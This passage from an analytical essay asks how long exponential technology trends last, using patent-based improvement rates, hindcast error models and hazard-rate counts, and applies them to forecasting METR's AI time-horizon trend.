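P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

Here k is the number of trends that ended, and F is the forecaster's prior for θ.

In the invented class of 40 trends from earlier, ten ended. If every value of θ was equally likely at first, the chance that the next trend in the class ends is 11/42, or 26%. For the 12 hardware trends, two of which ended, it is 3/14, or 21%. Either figure applies to AI only if AI is exchangeable with the trends used to calculate it. To test this for the class of 40, a forecaster can add AI's trend and imagine learning that exactly ten of the 41 ended, but not which ones. A forecaster who would give AI's trend a 10/41 chance of being among the ten, the same as every other trend, is treating AI as exchangeable.

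The condition concerns what the forecaster knows, so the trends don't have to be physically alike. A difference between AI and aluminium matters only if there is a reason to think it makes AI's trend last longer or end sooner. Forecasters have such reasons, for example that AI's trend is unusually fast and that AI now helps with AI research, so few of them would give it a probability of exactly 10/41.

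A forecaster who knows whether AI's differences from other technologies raise or lower the probability should adjust it accordingly. One who believes AI is different but doesn't know in which direction should widen the range of plausible rates without moving its middle. A hierarchical model, which gives each technology its own rate but draws all the rates from a shared distribution, can represent both adjustments.

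Norton would require a fact about the cases themselves, which for technologies might be a shared process that keeps performance growing exponentially. Exchangeability would not be enough, because a forecaster may judge cases exchangeable simply from knowing little about them.

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) propose such a process. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas about how to make things work, often borrowing them from other fields. The Wright brothers drew on cycling, the wing tips of birds and the vanes of windmills to work out how to control an aircraft. New ideas can combine with all the earlier ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. Technologies draw on this common stock but improve at different rates. Improvement is slower where changing one component disturbs many others, and faster where performance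 responds strongly to a design variable such as size.

If the model is right, forecasters have a reason to pool technologies that look nothing alike. The model also implies that growth lasts only while science supplies new basic ideas, because existing ideas allow only so many combinations. But Basnet and Magee set out to explain growth that researchers already knew to be exponential, which is easier than predicting when it will stop. Forecasters would still need to know how often the supply of ideas fails.

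*The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, argues that the central disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims. Two forecasters who know the same histories could still disagree about AI because one wants a prior that is right on average across technologies, while the other will use only cases that share a known mechanism with AI.

### How fast technologies improve, estimated from patents

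The broadest survey of technologies, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), measures how fast they improve rather than how long the improvement lasts. Researchers had long performance records for only about 30 technologies, but the survey used patents to estimate rates for 1,757. Together, these technologies account for 97% of the 5.1 million US patents in its data, which were granted between 1976 and 2015.

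US patents carried codes from two separate classification systems. Singh and colleagues treated the overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other as a technology, provided it held enough patents. They then measured how central each technology's patents were in the network of citations, meaning how often they lay on the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Earlier work by Triulzi and others had found a correlation of 0.8 between a measure of this kind and the logarithm of the improvement rate. Fitting the 30 measured technologies gave the formula

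k = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

multiplied by a statistical correction. X is the average centrality of a technology's patents on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is its improvement rate. At X = 0.5 the formula gives about 15% a year before the correction, and each further 0.1 of centrality raises the rate by 86%.

Technologies improved by an average of 19% a year, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and more than 60% improved by less than 12.5%. Mechanical skin treatments such as hair removal improved slowest, at 1.9%, and software for managing networks improved fastest, at 228.8%. The 20 fastest all involved software. The number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of research effort, explained only about 2% of the variation in rates.

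The highest estimates are the least well supported. Measured rates run from about 3% to 65% a year, so the estimate of 228.8% is three and a half times the highest measured rate. All the highest estimates are for software, and Singh and colleagues say that long performance records for software hardly exist. They also assume that each technology improves at a constant rate, so their results cannot show whether any trend persisted.

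Forecasters can still use these rates to judge how unusual AI is. Under one proposed test, a comparison is a mere analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Singh and colleagues' k, in e^(kt), is the growth rate g in the formula for exponential growth. METR's doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record corresponds to a k of 129% a year. That is twice the fastest measured rate, but almost exactly the patent-based estimate for the design of liquid-crystal displays. The doubling time of 89 days since 2024 corresponds to 284% a year, higher than any of the 1,757 estimates.

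AI's growth rate puts it at the edge of the class or outside it, but growth rates depend on the unit. If chipmakers counted the components along one edge of a square chip instead of all of them, the same progress would show half the growth rate. Persistence is easier to compare because growth in both counts would slow by the same proportion at the same time, so both trends would end together. AI's speed therefore doesn't rule out comparing its persistence with that of slower technologies, although a fast trend may reach its ceiling sooner.

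### Algorithms improve in jumps

Algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow, have improved much less regularly than hardware. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if the number of steps it needs in the worst case grows more slowly with problem size than it did for earlier algorithms. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

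Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the number of steps grew exponentially with problem size for the first algorithm but not for a later one. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion.

One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first, in 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Later ones took about n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found one that took about n. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of one million, about 50,000 and about 20, or about a trillion in all. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any algorithm has to read all n numbers. The gain averages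 about 250-fold a year from 1977 to 1982, but 87% a year if the period is extended to 2021, even though nothing changed in the last 39 years. A researcher compiling technology trends would have to decide whether a trend ended in 1982 or whether there were only three separate jumps.

In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families already known, but that share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already as good as theory allows, that the easy discoveries had been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

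These findings are weak evidence against a smooth AI trend, even though better algorithms are one of the drivers of AI progress. Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes most of modern machine learning. AI's trend also combines many methods with steadily improving hardware, and many irregular gains can add up to a fairly smooth line. The study is a better guide to the progress of a single method, which is likely to come in jumps with long gaps between them.

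### Cost, performance and adoption

Researchers track the cost, performance and adoption of technologies, and these trends flatten for different reasons. Costs stop falling when most of the price is materials or labour that can't get cheaper. Performance stops rising at a physical or economic limit that is often unknown in advance. Adoption flattens because a product runs out of new customers. If 20% of households own a product, for example, that share can double at most 2.3 more times before it reaches 100%.

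Adoption and performance can follow different curves in the same technology. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, treat performance as exponential and adoption as an S-curve. They propose that adoption takes off roughly when a new technology catches up with the one it replaces. If the old technology performs R times as well today, and the two improve at rates k_old and k_new, this takes

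ln R / (k_new − k_old)

years. With a hundredfold gap and rates of 5% and 50% a year, the wait is about ten years. Benson and Magee tested the idea on music and video by comparing how much of each a dollar could deliver over the internet and by posting discs. Both cases supported it, with considerable uncertainty about the timing. The switch from discs to the internet had to slow once most people had made it, but that put no limit on how cheap sending data could become.

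Every successful product's adoption eventually flattens, so a base rate from adoption data would exaggerate the chance that AI's abilities will flatten. The solar forecasts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also concern adoption, since they predict deployment. They may have repeatedly failed as much because solar power was far from filling its market as because the technology was improving.

Researchers using performance data must also choose whether to track single components or whole technologies. Singh and colleagues discuss older studies that found S-curves in performance. In Clayton Christensen's data, the flattening of individual components was specific to particular firms, and Rebecca Henderson found that an apparent flattening in an optical technique for making chips did not last. Singh and colleagues therefore track the best performance achieved anywhere in a technology. They hold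 that S-curves can describe short stretches of such a record, but that an exponential with random variation fits better over the long term.

### How the choice of class changes the answer

A base rate depends on the class of cases chosen to calculate it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The patent and algorithm studies illustrate this problem with real data for a forecaster who wants to know how often something improves faster than computer hardware.

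| Class | Number of cases | Share improving faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies in the patent study | 1,757 | 11% |
| Its 50 largest technologies | 50 | 38% |
| Its computing and communications technologies | 174 | 61% |
| Its technologies outside computing and communications | about 1,580 | 6% |
| Algorithm families, problems of size one thousand | 110 | 18% |
| Algorithm families, problems of size one million | 110 | 30% |
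| Algorithm families, problems of size one billion | 110 | 43% |

The standard of comparison for the patent study is 36.5% a year, the estimated rate for integrated circuits. For algorithms, it is the average growth of a standard processor benchmark. The answer ranges from 6% to 61% within the patent study alone. All three algorithm rows cover the same algorithm families and differ only in problem size. These figures concern speed, but persistence could well be just as sensitive to the choice.

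A narrower class is not automatically better. Computing technologies resemble AI more closely than technologies in general do, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only AI. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for people who make predictions about many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Someone forecasting hundreds of technology trends would notice if the forecasts for some group kept missing in the same direction, but someone forecasting only the time horizon will see one outcome, which is too few to reveal such a pattern.

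The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem also affects people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief rather than as frequencies, since the probability they give still depends on which facts about the case they take into account.

The same difficulty underlies an online dispute among forecasters over whether "exponentials generally continue" is a usable prior. Supporters observe that people who focus on a trend's known drivers are often right that those drivers will give out but wrong that the trend will end, because new drivers replace them. Opponents reply that nothing guarantees the new drivers will arrive in time, so growth could stall for long periods between S-curves. They also cite counterexamples, such as Spain's economy after 2009. The best question in the exchange was which kinds of trends the rule has predicted well, but nobody produced a count.

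Some of the disagreement about whether exponentials continue is about what counts as continuing. Both sides cited world population in their own favour. Population has grown by about 83 million people a year, or a billion every 12 years, for some 60 years. That was 2.1% growth when there were four billion people and 1.0% when there were eight billion. If an exponential trend ends when its growth rate falls below half the earlier rate, this one has ended. Yet population kept rising throughout, and many people who predicted a halt were wrong.

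Some of these choices are fairly easy when the question is how long AI's trend will last. Adoption series have a ceiling that AI's abilities lack, so they belong in a separate class. Cost and performance series are more comparable to AI's trend, provided that whoever collected them did not favour technologies that lasted. Computing may deserve its own base rate.

It is harder to decide whether the time horizon is more like the track record of a whole technology or of a single component. METR's measure would count any system that can do the tasks, which makes it look like a whole technology. But every model that has set the record since GPT-2 has been a language model. If progress in language models slowed, the trend would end unless another method took over in time. Forecasters who take their base rate from whole technologies are assuming that another method would take over.

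## Measuring how far extrapolated technology trends have missed

Forecasters can use other technologies to measure how far trend extrapolation has missed. For example, a researcher can take the trend in transistor prices up to 1980, extend it to 1990, and compare the result with the actual 1990 price. Repeating this for many products and dates shows how large the errors usually are at each distance into the future. Forecasters can then put a margin of error of that size around an extrapolated AI trend. This is the easiest kind of base rate to collect because nobody has to decide when any of the old trends ended.

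This exercise is a hindcast, in which a researcher makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then scores it against what happened.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first statistically rigorous comparison of this kind. Each of their 62 series gives yearly unit costs and production for 10 to 39 years. They used every series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and had no missing years.

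They tested six laws. Four were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on how much the industry makes each year rather than on how much it has ever made. The other two were Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's.

For each technology and each usable date, Nagy and colleagues fitted every law to the earlier years and forecast the later ones. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so predicting double the true cost counted the same as predicting half of it. They soon dropped Nordhaus's combination because it forecast erratically despite fitting past data well, a sign that it had been fitting noise. Fitting a flexible curve to AI's short record carries the same risk.

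The other five laws performed almost equally well. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law slightly behind at long range. Goddard's law did worse at short range, and the Sinclair combination did worse at long range. The differences between laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. The square root of the logarithmic error rose in a straight line, typically by 0.025 for each year ahead, so the error itself grew faster and faster. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five. These margins are the expected size of a miss, so larger misses would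 not be surprising.

### Why Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tie

Wright's law uses production data that Moore's law ignores, so one might expect it to win easily. Sahal explained in 1979 why it might not: the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cost changes by μ a year, with μ negative when cost is falling, and cumulative production grows at rate r, the exponent in Wright's law is

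w = −μ/r

(μ replaces the −m in the earlier formula for Moore's law, because m will soon stand for years of data.)

Nagy and colleagues measured μ, r and w separately for each technology and found that the values fit this equation closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the check on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). For solar modules they found μ = −0.121 and r = 0.318, which implies w = 0.381. Their direct estimate of w was 0.380, which means that the price fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

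Production can be quite irregular, but cumulative production is much smoother because one year adds little to a total built up over many years. Lafond and colleagues showed that if production grows at an average rate g with volatility σ, the volatility of growth in cumulative production is roughly σ · √tanh(g/2). At 10% growth a year, that is about 22% of σ. Cumulative production therefore grows at an almost steady rate, and a law based on it gives almost the same forecasts as a law based on time.

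Both studies also gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying it with the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate when an industry continues as before. They prefer Wright's law for deciding whether to subsidise production, provided that production causes costs to fall, which they say nobody has established.

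The two laws give different forecasts when production growth slows. If solar manufacturers stopped expanding and made the same number of modules every year, cumulative production would take about three years to double, about six more to double again, and more than twelve more to double a third time. After 20 years, the price would be 47% of its starting level under Wright's law and 9% under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of slowing production to determine which law would be right. The same question will arise for AI if the growth of its inputs, such as computing power, slows.

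Forecasters who choose Wright's law must therefore also forecast production, and that forecast may be very uncertain. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, expect solar power to supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, a 16-fold range. If cumulative production varied by the same factor, Wright's law would put module prices almost three times as high at the low end of that range as at the high end. Forecasters also have to assume how far experience carries over between regions, designs and parts of a plant. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that projections differed materially with this assumption, even at the same learning rate.

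### A formula for the size of the miss

Nagy and colleagues measured errors but had no theory of how large they should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supplied one by treating Moore's law as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year the logarithm changes by the drift μ plus a random shock n. The standard deviation of the shocks is the volatility, K.

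In this model, shocks last, so if a silicon shortage raises the price of solar modules by 20%, a forecaster using a random walk starts from the new, higher price. A forecaster using a fitted trend line expects the price to return to the line. Nagy and colleagues used fitted lines, and their solar forecast began with an abrupt drop because recent prices had been above the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

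To forecast h years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last m years as their estimate of the drift, μ̂, and extend it from the latest value. The error is then

error = h(μ − μ̂) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_h)

The part in the second bracket is the sum of h future shocks, with a variance of K²h. The other part comes from extending the wrong slope. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and carrying it forward h years multiplies that by h². Adding the two gives

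variance of the error = K² · (h + h²/m)

Future shocks contribute more to the error than the wrong slope does until h = m, when the forecaster is looking as far ahead as the data go back and the two contribute equally. Beyond that, the wrong slope contributes more. With seven years of data, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.1 times K at one year ahead, 3.7 times K at seven years and 6.5 times K at 14 years.

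Forecasters usually have to estimate K from the same few years of data they use to estimate the drift. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails. Switching distributions doubles the expected squared error when there are five years of data, but makes little difference when there are 30.

The errors in their hindcasts were larger than this. Mean squared errors came out about twice as high as the formula predicted, and Farmer and Lafond put this down to autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to follow a good year and a bad year to follow a bad one. They added part of the previous year's shock to each yearly change:

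yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

With θ above zero, shocks partly reinforce one another instead of cancelling out, and the variance of the error becomes

K² · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to zero gives the earlier formula. At θ = 0.63, the value they chose, the variance is about 1.9 times what the earlier formula gives for long forecasts from long records.

### What the hindcasts found

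Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, cane sugar, onshore gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

This filter probably makes extrapolation look safer than it is. Farmer and Lafond applied it to each whole series, including the years they were going to forecast. If a product's cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten, it would probably fail the test, and the large misses at its turning point would never enter the results. Forecasters looking at AI know only that its trend has been strong so far, so they cannot apply the same filter. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis many times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the pattern of errors stayed the same. But these repeats did not test the filter, because they never included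 the 13 series it had dropped.

The remaining sample is also lopsided. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Many of the chemical and metal series stop around 1970 because they come from a book published in 1972.

Farmer and Lafond based each hindcast on only the previous five yearly changes, which allowed 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Long series allow many more forecasts than short ones. Their method implies that a single 79-year series on American milk accounts for about a fifth of the total. When they gave every technology equal weight, the results were qualitatively unchanged.

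The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, and with θ = 0.63 the formula matched them well at almost every distance. But Farmer and Lafond had chosen 0.63 to fit these errors, so the match is weaker evidence for the formula than if they had set θ independently. When they estimated θ from each series and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value because the actual errors were too large for it. They suspect that the series are too short to measure θ well.

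Another possible reason is that trends sometimes break. Farmer and Lafond say that several of their series contain clear breaks, where the trend changes, which they did not model. The resulting misses are still among the 6,391 errors, so a θ chosen to match the errors may partly compensate for them. Forecasters who use the formula are therefore allowing for an average amount of breakage, at least among technologies that passed the filter. But the formula treats every miss as an accumulation of ordinary shocks, so the probability of a break has to be estimated separately, by counting the trends that ended.

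Farmer and Lafond conclude that trend breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Part of their evidence is that forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to 16 years. Too few series were long enough to test longer periods well. If growth rates changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. This supports extrapolating from METR's full record rather than only the years since 2024, although AI's growth rate has clearly changed once already.

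They also found that progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted for forecasts more than about 11 years ahead. Shorter forecasts showed no significant bias. The size of the long-range bias is uncertain because few series are long enough to test the longest forecasts, but one would expect such a bias if some of the trends were gradually flattening.

In an online exchange about this research, one sceptic thought that many of the plotted series levelled off like S-curves. Another participant saw only a few that did, and both accepted that judging by eye could not settle it. The sceptic also suspected that each industry's own progress follows S-curves, but that cheaper inputs from other industries hide them. The sceptic suggested holding input prices constant to find out, but nobody in the exchange did this.

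The hindcasts answer part of the objection. Extrapolations a few years ahead were not too optimistic, and adding old data did not make them worse. Both would have happened if most of the series had been flattening quickly. However, many of the chemical series cover fewer than 20 years, which is too short to rule out a slow S-curve. The part of the objection about inputs matters more for explaining why a trend continues than for predicting whether it will.

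The three studies by Nagy, Farmer, Lafond and their colleagues also provide less support than three independent papers would. They draw mostly on the same database, Farmer is an author of all three, and Lafond's review presents this line of work as a single research programme. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because their series come from the literature and people tend to publish learning curves for products that got cheaper.

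### Faster technologies are less predictable

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have higher volatility. A straight line through their 53 technologies gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 · |μ|

and accounts for 87% of the variation in K. A fit on logarithmic scales gives K = 0.51 · |μ|^0.72 and accounts for 73% of the variation on those scales. The two formulas give similar answers for most of the technologies, but they diverge for very fast ones.

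| Technology | Improvement per year (in logarithms) | Volatility | Volatility divided by improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. Whatever the cause, a forecaster should not assume that a very fast trend is also very steady.

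### Solar power since 2013, and the record of experts

Farmer and Lafond published one forecast of future prices, for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending the 10% yearly price decline gives a median of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

For 2024, the same formula gives a median of 27 cents and a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. Modules sold that year for roughly 10 to 30 cents per watt, depending on the market, or about 8 to 23 cents in 2013 dollars. The forecast correctly predicted that prices would fall, though they fell somewhat faster than the trend. This was a weak test of the range, because even a 50% price rise would have fallen inside it.

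Many other forecasters expected solar progress to slow. *Clean technology cost projections*, a survey of the cost figures that energy modellers use, reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that, for several decades, put American nuclear costs at about a third of the actual costs.

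Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts of energy costs with projections from experience curves in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (2021). The experience curves had been more accurate, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. The geothermal study adds that new technologies often have too little data for such a curve. For these, it recommends asking experts how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised, then using the learning rates of past technologies with similar features. Sievert and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 on two kinds of solar power and on onshore wind, and their projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%.

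This is fairly good evidence for preferring simple extrapolation to an expert's direct guess about costs. It is weaker evidence about AI, where experts may know of a coming change that isn't reflected in past cost data. It still suggests asking experts about a technology's features and estimating the growth rate from data.

### What the formula gives for AI

Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 had seven years of data showing METR's time horizon doubling every seven months, and wanted to forecast three years ahead. That rate is 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, or 3.57 over three years, which is about a 35-fold increase. Half of that logarithmic growth would be only a sixfold increase.

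With m = 7 and h = 3, the term h + h²/m is 4.29. With θ = 0.63, the full formula gives a variance of 6.7 · K², so the standard deviation of the error is 2.59 · K. To find the chance that growth is less than half the trend's, the forecaster divides the shortfall of 1.785 by 2.59 · K and looks up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

The chance of a shortfall at least this large depends mainly on the volatility, K. If K is 0.3, the shortfall is 2.3 standard deviations and the chance is about 1%. The straight-line relation between speed and volatility gives K = 0.92 for a trend this fast, which makes the shortfall only 0.75 standard deviations and the chance about 23%. (If the forecaster had estimated either volatility from the same seven years, the Student distribution would raise these figures to 3% and 24%.) Autocorrelation matters much less, since setting it to zero would lower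 the 23% only to 17%.

The logarithmic fit to the same 53 technologies gives K = 0.57 and a chance of about 11%. The table below shows the same calculation for the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using the years of data behind each.

| Doubling time | Growth per year (in logarithms) | Years of data | Chance with K = 0.3 | Chance with K from the logarithmic fit | Chance with K from the straight line |
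|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 7 | 1% | 11% | 23% |
| 196.5 days (all models) | 1.29 | 7 | 0.6% | 11% | 23% |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 1.94 | 3 | 0.05% | 11% | 25% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.84 | 2 | under 0.01% | 10% | 27% |

In the last two columns, the growth rate hardly affects the chance of falling below half the trend. That chance depends on the ratio of volatility to growth, and under both fitted relations volatility rises roughly in proportion to growth. With K fixed at 0.3, however, a slowdown looks less likely when recent growth is faster and comes from a shorter record. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to hold volatility fixed while changing the growth rate.

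The value of 0.3 is probably too low even for the seven-month trend. It would make volatility a quarter of growth, but the ratio is about 0.45 even for geothermal electricity, the steadiest of the 53 cost series. AI's own record also suggests a higher value. By an estimate given earlier, the time horizon grew threefold a year before 2024 and has grown tenfold a year since. Five years at the first rate and two at the second give a standard deviation of 0.59, even if growth was constant within each period.

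A human forecast implies nearly the same figure. Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The formula gives a range that wide one year ahead if volatility is about 0.55. With volatility between 0.55 and 0.59, the chance that growth over three years will be less than half the trend's is 10% to 12%.

All these volatilities are extrapolations or rough estimates. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the cost data, improved by 0.84 a year. METR's figure for all models is about one and a half times that, and since 2023 the time horizon has grown more than twice as fast as DNA sequencing improved. The two fitted relations disagree most at these speeds, where there are no cost data to choose between them. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by using other technologies' ratio of volatility to growth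 instead of their volatility, because a change of unit multiplies both by the same factor. The ratios of the five fastest technologies in the cost data give chances from 11%, for transistors, to 28%, for DNA sequencing.

The formula may also suit AI less well than it suits prices. Costs can go up or down, but a record for the best time horizon can't fall unless it is remeasured. With a volatility of 0.92, the formula still gives a 7% chance that the horizon will be lower in three years than today, which suggests that the 23% is too high. The formula is also symmetrical, so it makes growth of more than one and a half times the trend just as likely as growth of less than half the trend.

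Measurement errors also raise the measured volatility, but they do not accumulate as real shocks do. If METR overestimates the horizon one year and corrects the error the next, the chart shows a fast year and then a slow one, even if AI improved at a steady rate. The doubling time may be robust to errors in the human task times, as ErnestScribbler found, but in the random-walk model the growth rate is uncertain even with perfect measurements, because seven years is a small sample of yearly changes. At a volatility of 0.92, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.35 a year, or 29% of the rate itself, before adjusting for autocorrelation.

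Even a well-chosen volatility gives the chance of slow growth over a fixed period, which is different from the chance that the trend ends. If growth stopped for two years and then returned to its old rate, three-year growth would be a third of the trend's, even though the slowdown was temporary. A lasting break late in the third year might barely change three-year growth but would make a ten-year forecast badly wrong.

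## Estimating how often technology trends end

To estimate the chance that a trend ends, a forecaster has to count how many earlier trends ended and measure how long all of them ran. The estimate can change several-fold depending on what the forecaster counts as an end and how they treat trends that are still running.

### Counting ends and trend-years

The quantity to estimate is the hazard rate, which is the probability per year that a trend still running comes to an end. If a researcher finds D ends in Y trend-years, the estimate is

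h = D / Y

and the chance that a running trend ends within d years is 1 − e^(−hd).

In an invented example, three trends ended after 6, 10 and 14 years, and two others are still running after 20 and 30 years. Statisticians call the running trends censored, because only their minimum length is known. With a constant hazard h, a trend has probability e^(−ht) of lasting at least t years and density h · e^(−ht) of ending at t years. Multiplying the densities for the three ended trends by the probabilities for the two running ones gives h³ · e^(−80h), which is largest at h = 3/80. This estimate is the number of ends divided by the total years observed, so the running trends lower it by adding years without adding ends.

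| Treatment of the two running trends | Ends | Trend-years | Hazard per year | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored | 3 | 80 | 3.75% | 7% |
| Left out | 3 | 30 | 10% | 18% |
| Treated as ending today | 5 | 80 | 6.25% | 12% |

Another mistake is to count the trends that are still running as successes and conclude that 40% of trends last. At a hazard of 3.75% a year, a trend has only a 15% chance of lasting another 50 years.

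The count should also exclude the years before researchers noticed each trend. If they notice a trend only after it has run for five years, it could not have ended during those years, and counting them makes trends look more durable than they are. Removing five years from each of the five trends leaves 55 trend-years and raises the hazard to 5.5%. The most recent years should come out too, because a fall in growth counts as an end only if it lasts. If it must last three years, nobody can yet confirm an end in the latest three years of data.

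With so few ends, the estimate is very rough. Three ends in 80 trend-years are compatible with any hazard from about 0.8% to 11% a year. To estimate the hazard to within a fifth, a researcher would need about 100 ends, and so probably several hundred trends.

### One record of chip density, counted several ways

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) examines the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel sold in each year from 1959 to 2013. It measures transistors per square millimetre because some of the growth in transistors per chip came from larger chips rather than smaller transistors. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years.

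"Moore's Law Revisited Through Intel Chip Density" fits three kinds of curve to the record of transistor density. The first is a pair of exponentials, with density doubling every 17 months at first and every 33 months from 1973. The second is a pair of S-curves centred on 1979 and 2008. The third is a chain of six S-curves, each lasting 7 to 11 years. In each of the six, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

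| Measure and fitted curve | Growth after the change, as a share of growth before | Ends if the threshold is half | Ends if the threshold is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, two exponentials (14, then 25 months) | 56% | 0 | 1 |
| Transistors per mm², two exponentials (17, then 33 months) | 52% | 0 | 1 |
| Transistors per mm², six waves, with three flat years counted as lasting | near zero | 5 | 5 |

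Over these 54 years, the hazard is zero, 1.9% or 9.3% a year, which gives a zero, 4% or 17% chance of an end within two years. The top two rows would differ at a threshold of 55%, because only density would then show an end. Clock speed for the same kind of chip stalled in the mid-2000s and would show an end at any of these thresholds.

Burg and Ausubel prefer the six waves. On their statistical score, which penalises extra parameters, the six waves do best, followed by the two S-curves and then the exponentials. The exponentials also miss systematically, with every point since 1999 above the fitted line. But six S-curves have 18 parameters for about half a century of yearly data, and the procedure that chose their starting values searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches. One company's best product also tends to plateau between generations of its manufacturing process, even if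 the industry is improving steadily.

Growth resumed after each of these pauses, so a forecaster looking ten years ahead should count a fall in growth as the end of a trend only if it lasts more than three years. A company planning its next two products would want to count the pauses too.

Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014, so the record is cut short. Burg and Ausubel saw miniaturisation slowing after 2000 and guessed that one or two more waves would follow before density levelled off.

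### What researchers have counted so far

The largest hand-made collection of technology trends is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. AI Impacts extended each trend from its past rate and looked for points where many years of progress arrived at once. The group found at least one jump worth ten years or more of progress in 20 of the 38 trends. In 12 trends, a jump was worth at least a century and also stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

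*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also reports changes in growth rate. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

Every change the group quantifies is a speed-up. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a discovery in 1987. Annual gains in the land speed record went from 1.8 mph to 164 mph. The same histories contain long stalls, which the researchers describe but did not set out to count. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. About 40 years passed before anyone built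 a ship larger than the steamship *Great Eastern*.

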